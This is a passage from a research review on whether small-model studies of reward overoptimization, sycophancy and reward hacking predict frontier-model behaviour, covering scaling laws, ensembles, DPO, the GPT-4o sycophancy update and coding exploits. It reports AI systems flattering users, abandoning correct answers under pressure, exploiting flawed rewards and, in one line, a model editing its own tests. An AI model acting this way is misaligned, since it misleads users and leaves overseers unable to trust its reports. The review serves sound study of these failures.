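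It is hard to predict how much small-model results exaggerate overoptimization. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4 for a 3B reward model and falls by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size. A 300B reward model would then have a $\beta$ of 0.3, and the peak would be at about 106 nats. If the trend slows and $\beta$ falls only to 0.35, the peak would be at about 41 nats. Measurements that stop at 3B don't show which case is right.

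Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same proxy, expecting the larger one to exploit it sooner. The 6B policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A second, much larger proxy gave similar results. If this holds more widely, a frontier system's policy size makes extrapolation less difficult than its reward model's size and training data do.

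Two sizes that differ by a factor of five are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the equations may not hold for models that can. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which edited its own tests, was already closer to having that ability than GPT-3.

### Simulated and human labels

A gold model gives consistent labels, while people disagree with one another and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) tested whether this difference matters. It trained LLaMA 7B with several methods on comparisons from three sources: paid crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a noisy simulation. The simulation used 13 prompts across three OpenAI models and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

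When crowdworkers provided the labels, the models' win rate against an OpenAI model rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. This hump is therefore more than an artefact of treating one reward model as the truth. The noisy simulation also produced a hump. When the GPT-4 prompt provided the labels, the win rate never fell, although GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). A researcher who relied on GPT-4's labels would have thought it safe to optimize for much longer. They would also have ranked best-of-1,024 well above PPO, whereas the crowdworkers preferred PPO.

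Agreement with people is a poor test of whether simulated labels will reproduce overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues suspected that variability in human labels makes the reward model worse and so easier to exploit. When they varied the parts of their simulation, reversing some of the labels accounted for most of the effect. But they chose to reverse 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced a decline, so the match with human data is less impressive than it looks.

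Overoptimization doesn't require label noise, since Gao and colleagues' labels had none and their gold scores still fell. Noise probably makes gold scores peak earlier. Gao and colleagues used proxies as small as 3 million parameters and up to 60,000 samples, so they could reach a peak that a study with a 7B reward model and 1,024 samples might never reach. A flat or rising curve in a small study may only mean that the researchers stopped too soon or had unusually clean labels.

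The noisy simulation was good for comparing methods but bad for training. The methods ranked almost the same whether the feedback used to train and judge them came from the simulation or from people, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the team trained itself. But when people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy labels, its win rate was 43%, slightly below the 44% it had before PPO. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%.

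Human labels were also cheaper than one might expect. The team paid about $3,000 for the training comparisons and $242 for each model it evaluated, so a human-judged curve with ten points would cost roughly $5,400. For a small study, a few human-judged points would be a worthwhile check on a gold model. Human judgments are still imperfect, because the crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and length is one of the traits that overoptimization tends to exaggerate.

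### Open reward models and ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments with open models. Their policy was a 1.4B Pythia model, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model was Dubois and colleagues' 7B reward model, trained on human preferences. They found the same general trends, but with best-of-n they had difficulty seeing a decline in gold reward within 12,500 samples unless they reversed a quarter of the labels. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward for PPO with OPT, another open model family, using a 1.3B proxy and a 6.7B gold model.

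Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy for overoptimization, which was to combine the scores of five reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Suppose the five models give one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and all give another answer 2.4. The 5.0 probably reflects a flaw in the fifth model. Averaging still ranks the first answer higher, by 2.6 to 2.4. Taking the lowest score ranks the second answer higher, by 2.4 to 1.9. Subtracting half the variance from the average, as a penalty for disagreement, also ranks the second answer higher, because the first answer's score drops to about 1.9 while the second's stays at 2.4.

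With best-of-n, both cautious methods eliminated the decline. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced its performance.

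An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. Five reward models trained on labels from annotators who like long answers will all score long answers highly, even if their seeds differ. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This weakness may be hard to see when a gold model provides the labels, because those labels always match the preferences they are meant to measure.

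The experiment also suggests that overoptimization can depend on the seed. The reward model with the highest error on held-out comparisons was not overoptimized, while others with lower errors were. Gao and colleagues had instead found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out error are equally robust. If Coste and colleagues are right, a company can't use its reward model's test accuracy to predict how much optimization the model will withstand, and a curve from one seed may not predict the curve from another.

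### DPO and similar methods

DPO has no separate reward model, so overoptimization in the usual sense is hard to define for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found that the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Looser constraints allowed more KL, and under the loosest ones the models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

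The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This effect of model size seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size. Under DPO, however, the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models held up better in both studies. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but neither team tested it.

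Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that small models do worse because their limited capacity makes them rely on simple features, such as answer length, which stop tracking quality outside the training data. Length explained much more of the 1B model's implicit reward than of the larger models'. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the overoptimization, however, so length can't be the only feature involved.

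### How much preference data allows

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues at MIT asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer, for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The argument models optimization as picking the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ answers is on average about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. A larger KL budget allows the policy to be more selective, so the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those. More KL than it takes to select that answer doesn't help. By this argument, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats of KL.

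To test the formula, the team used a 70B gold model from Nvidia and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the 0.6B proxy and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$, so returns clearly diminish as data grows. The exact form is less certain, because plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for taking the square root of $\log M$ is stronger for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with clean labels.

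Aouad and colleagues used the largest gold model in this line of research, but their setup is further from real RLHF than those of the earlier studies. They used no human labels and trained no policy, instead selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed 4B model had already written. They added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. Their formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so it describes how much a well-chosen budget can achieve, not what happens when a company exceeds it.

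### Which parts of the result transfer

The hump shape is the overoptimization result most likely to transfer to frontier systems. It first appeared in a company's models, and academics then found it in LLaMA, Pythia and OPT models, with PPO, best-of-n and DPO, and with people, GPT-4 and reward models as judges. A frontier developer that keeps optimizing against a fixed, learned reward model should expect the gold reward to fall eventually, but small experiments can't show whether its training runs last long enough to reach that point. The exact equation is less certain than the shape. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted their DPO results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well.

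The coefficients don't transfer, even between small experiments. When Dubois and colleagues switched from simulated to human labels, with the same model and algorithm, the best KL penalty went from 0.002 to 0.02. They also found that best-of-$n$ sampling worked best with $n$ around 16, which is less than 2 nats of KL, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula had to hold up to 10 nats. Papers can also measure KL differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated it as half the average squared log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is close to the true KL when the models are similar but can be far off when they aren't. A finding such as "quality peaks at 20 nats" therefore can't be applied to a company's model unless someone has measured that model.

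Among the remedies, more preference data and larger reward models helped in every study that varied them, so they probably help in frontier systems too. Ensembles still helped when Coste and colleagues increased the proxy reward model to 1.3B parameters, about the size of the policy, but these studies haven't shown that ensembles help when the reward model is as capable as a frontier system. An ensemble of frontier-sized reward models would also take a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces the compute by giving one reward model three output layers, but because these layers share the rest of the model, they may also share more of their errors.

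The KL penalty is the most doubtful remedy. Gao and colleagues found that it made training settle at a lower KL but did not improve the gold score at any given KL, so stopping early would have had the same effect in their setup. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, so a company might find otherwise. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty is more useful when combined with an ensemble, which is a reason to test remedies together as well as one at a time.

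### Refreshed reward models, rubrics and verifiers

All these experiments with learned rewards kept the reward model fixed, whereas companies can collect new comparisons during training and update it. New comparisons cover the unusual answers that the policy has started to write, which is where the old reward model was most likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer splits the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each:

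$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

After $k$ rounds, the gold score peaks at $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds would move the peak from 7.4 to 118 nats and quadruple the best gold score. That is almost certainly too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. They expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. Wolf and colleagues later studied repeated RLHF and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that retraining the reward model slowed overoptimization but brought smaller gains each time. A curve from a fixed reward model therefore probably overstates overoptimization at a company that retrains its reward model, by an unknown amount.

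Refreshing the reward model with new labels doesn't fix errors that those labels repeat, such as a consistent preference for flattering answers. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the extra rounds also don't change the losses that $\alpha$ reflects.

Rubrics and verifiers are harder to fit into this framework. A test suite has no parameters and isn't trained on comparisons, so neither the trend with reward-model size nor Aouad and colleagues' $M$ applies to it. A policy can overoptimize a verifier only if the verifier is sometimes wrong. A verifier with a gap gives full marks to any answer that exploits it, so the gold reward may fall suddenly when the policy discovers the exploit, instead of declining gradually. Researchers can still plot a proxy against a gold standard, for example by keeping a second, stricter set of tests out of training, but the 2022 formulas won't necessarily fit.

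Curves from frontier companies' current pipelines would settle much of this. The best-known curve from a lab is still the one Gao and colleagues at OpenAI produced with GPT-3 models, using a reward model as the gold standard. Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF found that the proxy score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Gao and colleagues saw much the same in their proxy scores, which kept rising after the gold scores had started to fall. So if a company publishes only its reward-model score, outsiders can't tell whether its model is past the peak in gold score.

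## Judging sycophancy results

Studies of overoptimization mostly agree on the shape of the curve, but studies of sycophancy disagree on whether larger models side with users more or less. Researchers also dispute whether RLHF creates the behaviour or strengthens something a base model already does. Much of the conflict arises because the tests measure different behaviours under the name "sycophancy": siding with a user on politics, accepting a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and withdrawing a right answer when the user objects. A model can do one of these often and another rarely.

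### Opinions, facts and model size

The best-known evidence that sycophancy grows with model size comes from opinion questions. In 2022 Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published tests in which users introduce themselves, reveal their views and ask a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's views. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, describe the main result as models agreeing with users more as model size increases, up to 52 billion parameters.

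Wei and colleagues ran these tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8B model to the 62B one, and by a further 10.0% from 62B to 540B. When the prompt left out the user's views, the models no longer favoured answers that matched those views. The researchers had no firm explanation for the trend, but suggested that larger models may be better at spotting which option fits the user's views. Instruction tuning also raised agreement, by 26.0% on average in the 8B model. The tuning was supervised and used no reward model, so sycophancy can rise without RLHF.

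Later papers disagree about what the 2022 study found on RLHF. Wei and colleagues first write that RLHF increased sycophancy, and later that it did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, write that RLHF neither increased nor removed the models' agreement with users. The last two descriptions are compatible if the effect was small and varied between tests. All three imply that RLHF did not remove the behaviour. The study is therefore poor support for the common claim that RLHF causes sycophancy, especially as the models already agreed with users before RLHF.

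Even the trend in base models did not appear everywhere. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is", as a reader suggested, the rates were 56.7% and 52.6%. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. The companies trained on different text, which may explain the difference. Anthropic's starting model may also not have been a plain base model, because the company's training process at the time could include teaching it to imitate a polite assistant before RLHF.

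Larger models usually do better when a question has a right answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models of 0.3B to 32B on questions each model could already answer. They offered the right answer and a plausible wrong one, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong one. An expert's endorsement changed the model's answer in 55% of trials, and a user's in 17% to 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. When the user gave a role, such as student or professor, but endorsed neither answer, the model's answer changed in fewer than 1% of trials.

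Four other studies examine model size and reach different results: *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), *SyPS* (2026), *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) and *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026).

| Study | What it counted | Models | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Siding with the user on a matter of opinion | PaLM, 8B to 540B | More sycophancy |
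| De Marez and colleagues | Giving up a known fact for a wrong answer endorsed in the prompt | Six open families, 0.3B to 32B | Less in instruction-tuned models, no clear trend in base models |
| *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | Following a wrong opinion in the prompt | Several families, including Qwen | Less, but no better at correcting their own errors |
| *SyPS* | Sensitivity to social cues in the prompt | Up to 70B | Lowest at 70B, with a wide spread between 7B and 14B |
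| *Sycophancy under Pressure* | Accepting misleading claims about science | Open and company models | No clear trend |
| Shah and colleagues | Giving an image a high score without citing evidence for it | Six vision-language models, 450M to 8B | Less |

The strongest correlation in this group is also the least relevant. Shah and colleagues report −0.96 between model size and sycophancy, but they tested only six models, each from a different developer. The models graded how well a portrait matched a written description, with no user opinion to agree with. The study measured careless, overly generous grading, which a larger model could avoid just by seeing the picture better.

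A size trend can be unreliable even among one developer's models. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, the 32B Qwen model was less sycophantic than the 72B one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise resisted better than the larger Pro. Small tests add uncertainty. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) put only 30 multi-turn questions to Qwen3.5-2B. The model gave in on 36.7% of them, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

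How often a model yields to a user may depend more on the kind of question than on the model. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) sorts tasks by how hard the user's claim is to check and whether agreeing would break a rule from the model's training. This grouping explained far more of the variation in yielding than model family did. Two studies that use different questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about model size without either being wrong.

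### When small models give the wrong sign

Model size can also reverse the apparent effect of post-training. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using whichever form of pressure worked best on each model. Tuning made 17 of them more robust. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7B, tuning typically raised the flip rate by 42 percentage points when it hurt and lowered it by only 9 when it helped.

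A researcher who tested only a 2B model could therefore report that post-training makes models more sycophantic, while one who tested only a 32B model could report the opposite, and both measurements would be correct. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because "instruction-tuned" here means whatever each developer did after pretraining.

Multi-turn tests have produced a similar dispute. SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies pressure over several messages and records how soon and how often a model changes its position. According to Yao and colleagues, its results for 17 models show that alignment tuning increases sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning make models more resistant. De Marez and colleagues say that the benchmark's comparison of base and tuned models in three open families shows no clear effect of post-training. The benchmark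 is weak evidence for either view of post-training because it compares only three families.

### Gap, push and flip

Most of these studies report a flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure. A flip rate mixes how strongly a suggestion moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated the two by reading the probabilities that a model gives to the letters of a multiple-choice question. They define the gap as

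$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{the model's own answer}) - \log p(\text{the suggested answer})$$

The push is the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In the invented example below, a user asks three models the same two-option question and suggests the wrong option.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Gap | Push | Gap after the suggestion | Probability after it | Flips? |
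|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 73% | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% | Yes |
| Tuned, equally swayed | 98% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% | No |
| Tuned, more easily swayed | 98% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% | No |

The user's suggestion shifted one tuned model as much as it shifted the base model, and the other even more, although both tuned models appear to be no longer sycophantic when judged by flip rate. A low flip rate can also come from a model keeping its wrong answers when the user is right, so it doesn't always reflect good judgement.

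Yao and colleagues applied this method to 13 checkpoints of 7B and 8B models from five lineages: four stages of OLMo 2, three of Tülu 3, and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model answered questions from four datasets, with and without sentences that named one of the options. The sentences varied in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke.

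Post-training increased the models' lead for their own answer by a factor of two to twenty. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the datasets, so the models had become much more certain but not much more knowledgeable. The push from the suggestion varied far less than the lead. The tuned models mostly flipped less than their base models because they started with a larger lead, not because the suggestion influenced them less.

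De Marez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with nearly the same calculation. On the questions that both versions of a model knew, instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, but they could detect no overall gain in resistance to pressure relative to each model's own confidence. They also point out that making models less overconfident could make them easier to talk out of a right answer, because that answer would have a smaller lead. Accuracy tests alone would not reveal this change.

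### Suggestions in the prompt and objections in conversation

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already gave some weight to claims in the prompt. A professor's statement influenced the models more than a statement from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Post-training mostly kept these preferences but changed their strength. The researchers picked ten comparisons between sentences, such as a forceful user's against a hesitant user's, and checked them in five pairs of base and released models on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same sentence had more influence on both models in the pair.

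Some of this apparent deference is probably not social. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. A model may choose a letter partly because that letter has just appeared in the prompt. This is a reason to include a bare mention as a control, as Yao and colleagues did, before attributing a base model's agreement to sycophancy.

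The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues used the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason or alternative answer. They divided each model's correct answers into five groups by how firmly it held them. The base models gave up at most 20% of answers in nearly every group, and almost none of their firmest. Released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. One base model, OLMo 2, is missing from the comparison because it stopped answering with a letter.

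Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the sentence "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew. When it came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at each stage after pretraining. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Its post-training recipe was an ordinary one, so post-training doesn't have to produce a model that gives in regardless of how firm its answer was.

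Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining and giving way comes from post-training. That summarizes their 13 checkpoints well, but it doesn't show that RLHF is responsible for giving way. Neither Tülu 3 nor OLMo 2 uses RLHF in the classic sense. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning alone produced the model that gave way most, and DPO then reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, giving way increased at every stage.

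The finding about base models is also less secure than the one about released models. A base model isn't trained to hold a conversation, and it may keep its answer because repeating an earlier letter is a likely continuation of the text. Llama 3.1's base model gave up its answer about half the time when the user named an alternative. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3B to 4B gave up their answers about half the time when the user simply challenged them.

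To see whether size mattered, Yao and colleagues ran the prompt test on Llama 3.1 at 70B and Qwen2.5 at up to 72B. The 70B base model held its answers less firmly than the 8B Instruct model, and the push did not shrink with size. But when a claim came from someone described as almost always wrong, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct discounted it by only 0.2 logits, the unit of gap and push, while the 14B, 32B and 72B versions discounted it by 3.6 to 4.3. A study of the 7B model alone would have missed this ability. The larger models were tested only on suggestions in the prompt, so the finding about objections in conversation still rests on 7B and 8B models that answered with a single letter and did no reasoning first.

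### How optimization amplifies agreement

If some post-training recipes make models more agreeable, the reward is an obvious possible cause. Sharma and colleagues studied this with Anthropic's preference data and models. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or matched the user's beliefs, then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though any one feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by only up to about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user, which sometimes conflict.

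Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude, the chosen answers were less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give an argument more praise when the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which again suggests that earlier training stages are partly responsible.

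The reward model was least reliable on convincing falsehoods. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, it scored a well-written endorsement of the misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher almost half the time. A frontier model can write more persuasive endorsements than a small one, so small-model experiments may understate this weakness.

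Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization will increase agreement with a false belief. They start from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{s r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $s$ is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the results to add up to one. (In terms of the KL penalty $\beta$ used earlier, $s = 1/\beta$.) If the model originally agrees with probability $p$, light optimization changes that probability by about

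$$s\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where the two bars are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never agrees, because optimization then has little to amplify. This may be one reason why knowledgeable models show little sycophancy on easy facts but more on questions that leave room for doubt.

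Under strong optimization, average rewards are not enough, because a few answers with very high rewards can dominate. The table gives two invented cases in which the model initially agrees 20% of the time. In case A, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. In case B, every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4.

| Strength $s$ | Case A: agrees | Case B: agrees |
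|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 19% |
| 1 | 29% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 91% |

In case B, agreeing answers score only 0.4 on average, so light training makes them less common. But a tenth of them are unusually persuasive, and heavier training makes those the norm. With the same data and reward, an academic group that stopped early would report that RLHF reduces sycophancy, while a company that trained for longer would see it increase.

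Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the annotators. It depends on how strongly annotators favor one side in pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, as well as on which side wins more often. Suppose agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine out of ten such pairs but only 1% in the tenth. A reward model that fits these votes will give agreeing answers a lower average score than correcting ones, because the large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the nine narrow wins. A simple tally of wins in a preference dataset can therefore be wrong about which kind of answer the reward model will favor on average.

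These results assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can fit it and an optimizer that reaches the ideal solution. To test the idea in practice, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before.

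This result is good evidence for the mechanism. It also implies that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the overall effect depends on which prompts a company trains on. The researchers generated the answers they scored by instructing the model to agree or disagree, which may have produced agreeing answers that are rare in ordinary use. Outsiders can run the same test on any public reward model, but companies rarely release theirs.

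### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of sycophancy in a frontier system. OpenAI first gave a short explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison called "relatively thin", then a longer one that he compared to a good report on a service outage. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company said that adding these ratings weakened other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check.

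OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the update's sycophancy, and its instructions to testers mentioned tone and style but not sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but users responded well to it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. OpenAI launched the update, then replaced it with an earlier version a few days later. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they measured what users liked, as did the reward they were meant to check, and so had the same weakness.

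The theory of reward amplification fits this account well. Sharma and colleagues warned in 2023 that preference data can reward agreement, although their evidence came from company models, not small open ones. Shapira and colleagues later conjectured that sycophancy will be greater when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to reward an answer that agrees with it. This applies closely to thumbs-up ratings, since ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, whereas independent annotators may not share the user's mistake. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but a university group could do so cheaply by collecting both kinds of rating for the same answers.

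The trends with model size would not have helped anyone predict the failure. By Willison's account, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch, so the product could change greatly under the same model name. Tests of whether a model sticks to the facts under pressure might also have missed the problem, since much of what users complained about was excessive praise, which a model can give while still getting facts right.

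### Newer tests of company models

Recent independent tests cover models from the frontier companies, though not their most capable ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures sycophancy in models that work with both images and text. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the models accepted it 57.91% of the time on average. Sycophancy in the models' written reasoning under this pressure ranged from 31.49% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 78.88% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Earlier small-model studies, such as *SyPS*, also found large differences between open models of similar size.

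The most effective kinds of pressure differed between open and frontier models. De Marez and colleagues found that an expert's endorsement worked best on the open models they tested, and that users had more influence when they claimed to be more certain. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, a plain statement worked better than an appeal to authority on almost every model, and expressing conviction had the least effect on all but one. The tests used different wording and formats as well as different models, so the reversal can't be attributed to frontier training.

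Training for reasoning did not reliably reduce sycophancy either. *Sycophancy under Pressure* found that reasoning models such as QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 resisted better than related models. But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave way in 18.0% of cases, against 13.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's rate may be misleadingly low, because the model was already so inclined to accept claims as true that it had little room to agree more. Since this comparison covers only one pair of OpenAI models, it cannot show that reasoning makes sycophancy worse, but it is a reason not to assume that reasoning solves the problem.

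Small models and company systems match most closely in how they respond to objections. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. Three years later, Yao and colleagues found that every released open model they tested also withdrew some correct answers under nearly the same objection. Their tests on small models helped explain the earlier frontier result by showing that the behaviour can appear as early as supervised fine-tuning. A company could look for the source in its own system by running the same two-message test on the checkpoint from each training stage.

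## Judging reward-hacking results

Results on how model size affects reward hacking conflict at least as much as those on sycophancy. In experiments from 2026 alone, hacking falls, stays level or rises as models get larger. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "reward hacking" for three different quantities: a model's ability to find an exploit, its inclination to use one, and the gap between its measured and real performance.

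### Ability, inclination and gap

Suppose a coding model tries every task honestly and solves a share $s$ of them. When it gets stuck, it can find an exploit with probability $a$ (its ability) and then uses it with probability $u$ (its inclination). If exploits always pass the tests, the measured pass rate is $s + (1-s)au$ and the real rate is $s$, so

$$\text{gap} = (1-s)\,a\,u$$

The figures in the table are invented.

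| Model and tasks | Solves honestly | Ability | Inclination | Measured pass rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ordinary tasks | 40% | 30% | 50% | 49% | 9 |
| Large model, ordinary tasks | 90% | 80% | 50% | 94% | 4 |
| Large model, harder tasks | 40% | 80% | 50% | 64% | 24 |
| Less inclined large model, harder tasks | 40% | 80% | 5% | 42.4% | 2.4 |

On ordinary tasks, the large model is much better at finding exploits than the small one, but its gap is less than half as big because it rarely gets stuck. On harder tasks, it gets stuck as often as the small model did on ordinary tasks, and its gap rises to 24 points. A study that gives every model the same easy tasks could therefore show that hacking decreases with model size, even if it increases on the harder tasks that people give larger models.

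Real models often break the assumptions behind this formula. A model may use an exploit on a task it could have solved. A gap can also appear without an exploit, when a genuine but incomplete solution passes weak tests.

Each quantity has to be measured separately, because a low score on one is weak evidence about the others. Researchers can measure ability by instructing a model to look for exploits, and inclination by counting how often it uses them without that instruction. To measure the gap, they need a gold standard, such as a set of tests that the model never sees.

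### Abrupt shifts in early agents

The classic evidence that reward hacking grows with capability predates ChatGPT. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

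In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Highway traffic then moved faster, which raised the reward, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destination.

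With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and with four of those the decline was abrupt. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a high correlation is not good evidence that a reward is safe to optimize. True performance also fell in some cases where network size was fixed. In the Atari game, more training improved it at first and then harmed it, and in the traffic simulation, finer control of the cars harmed it.

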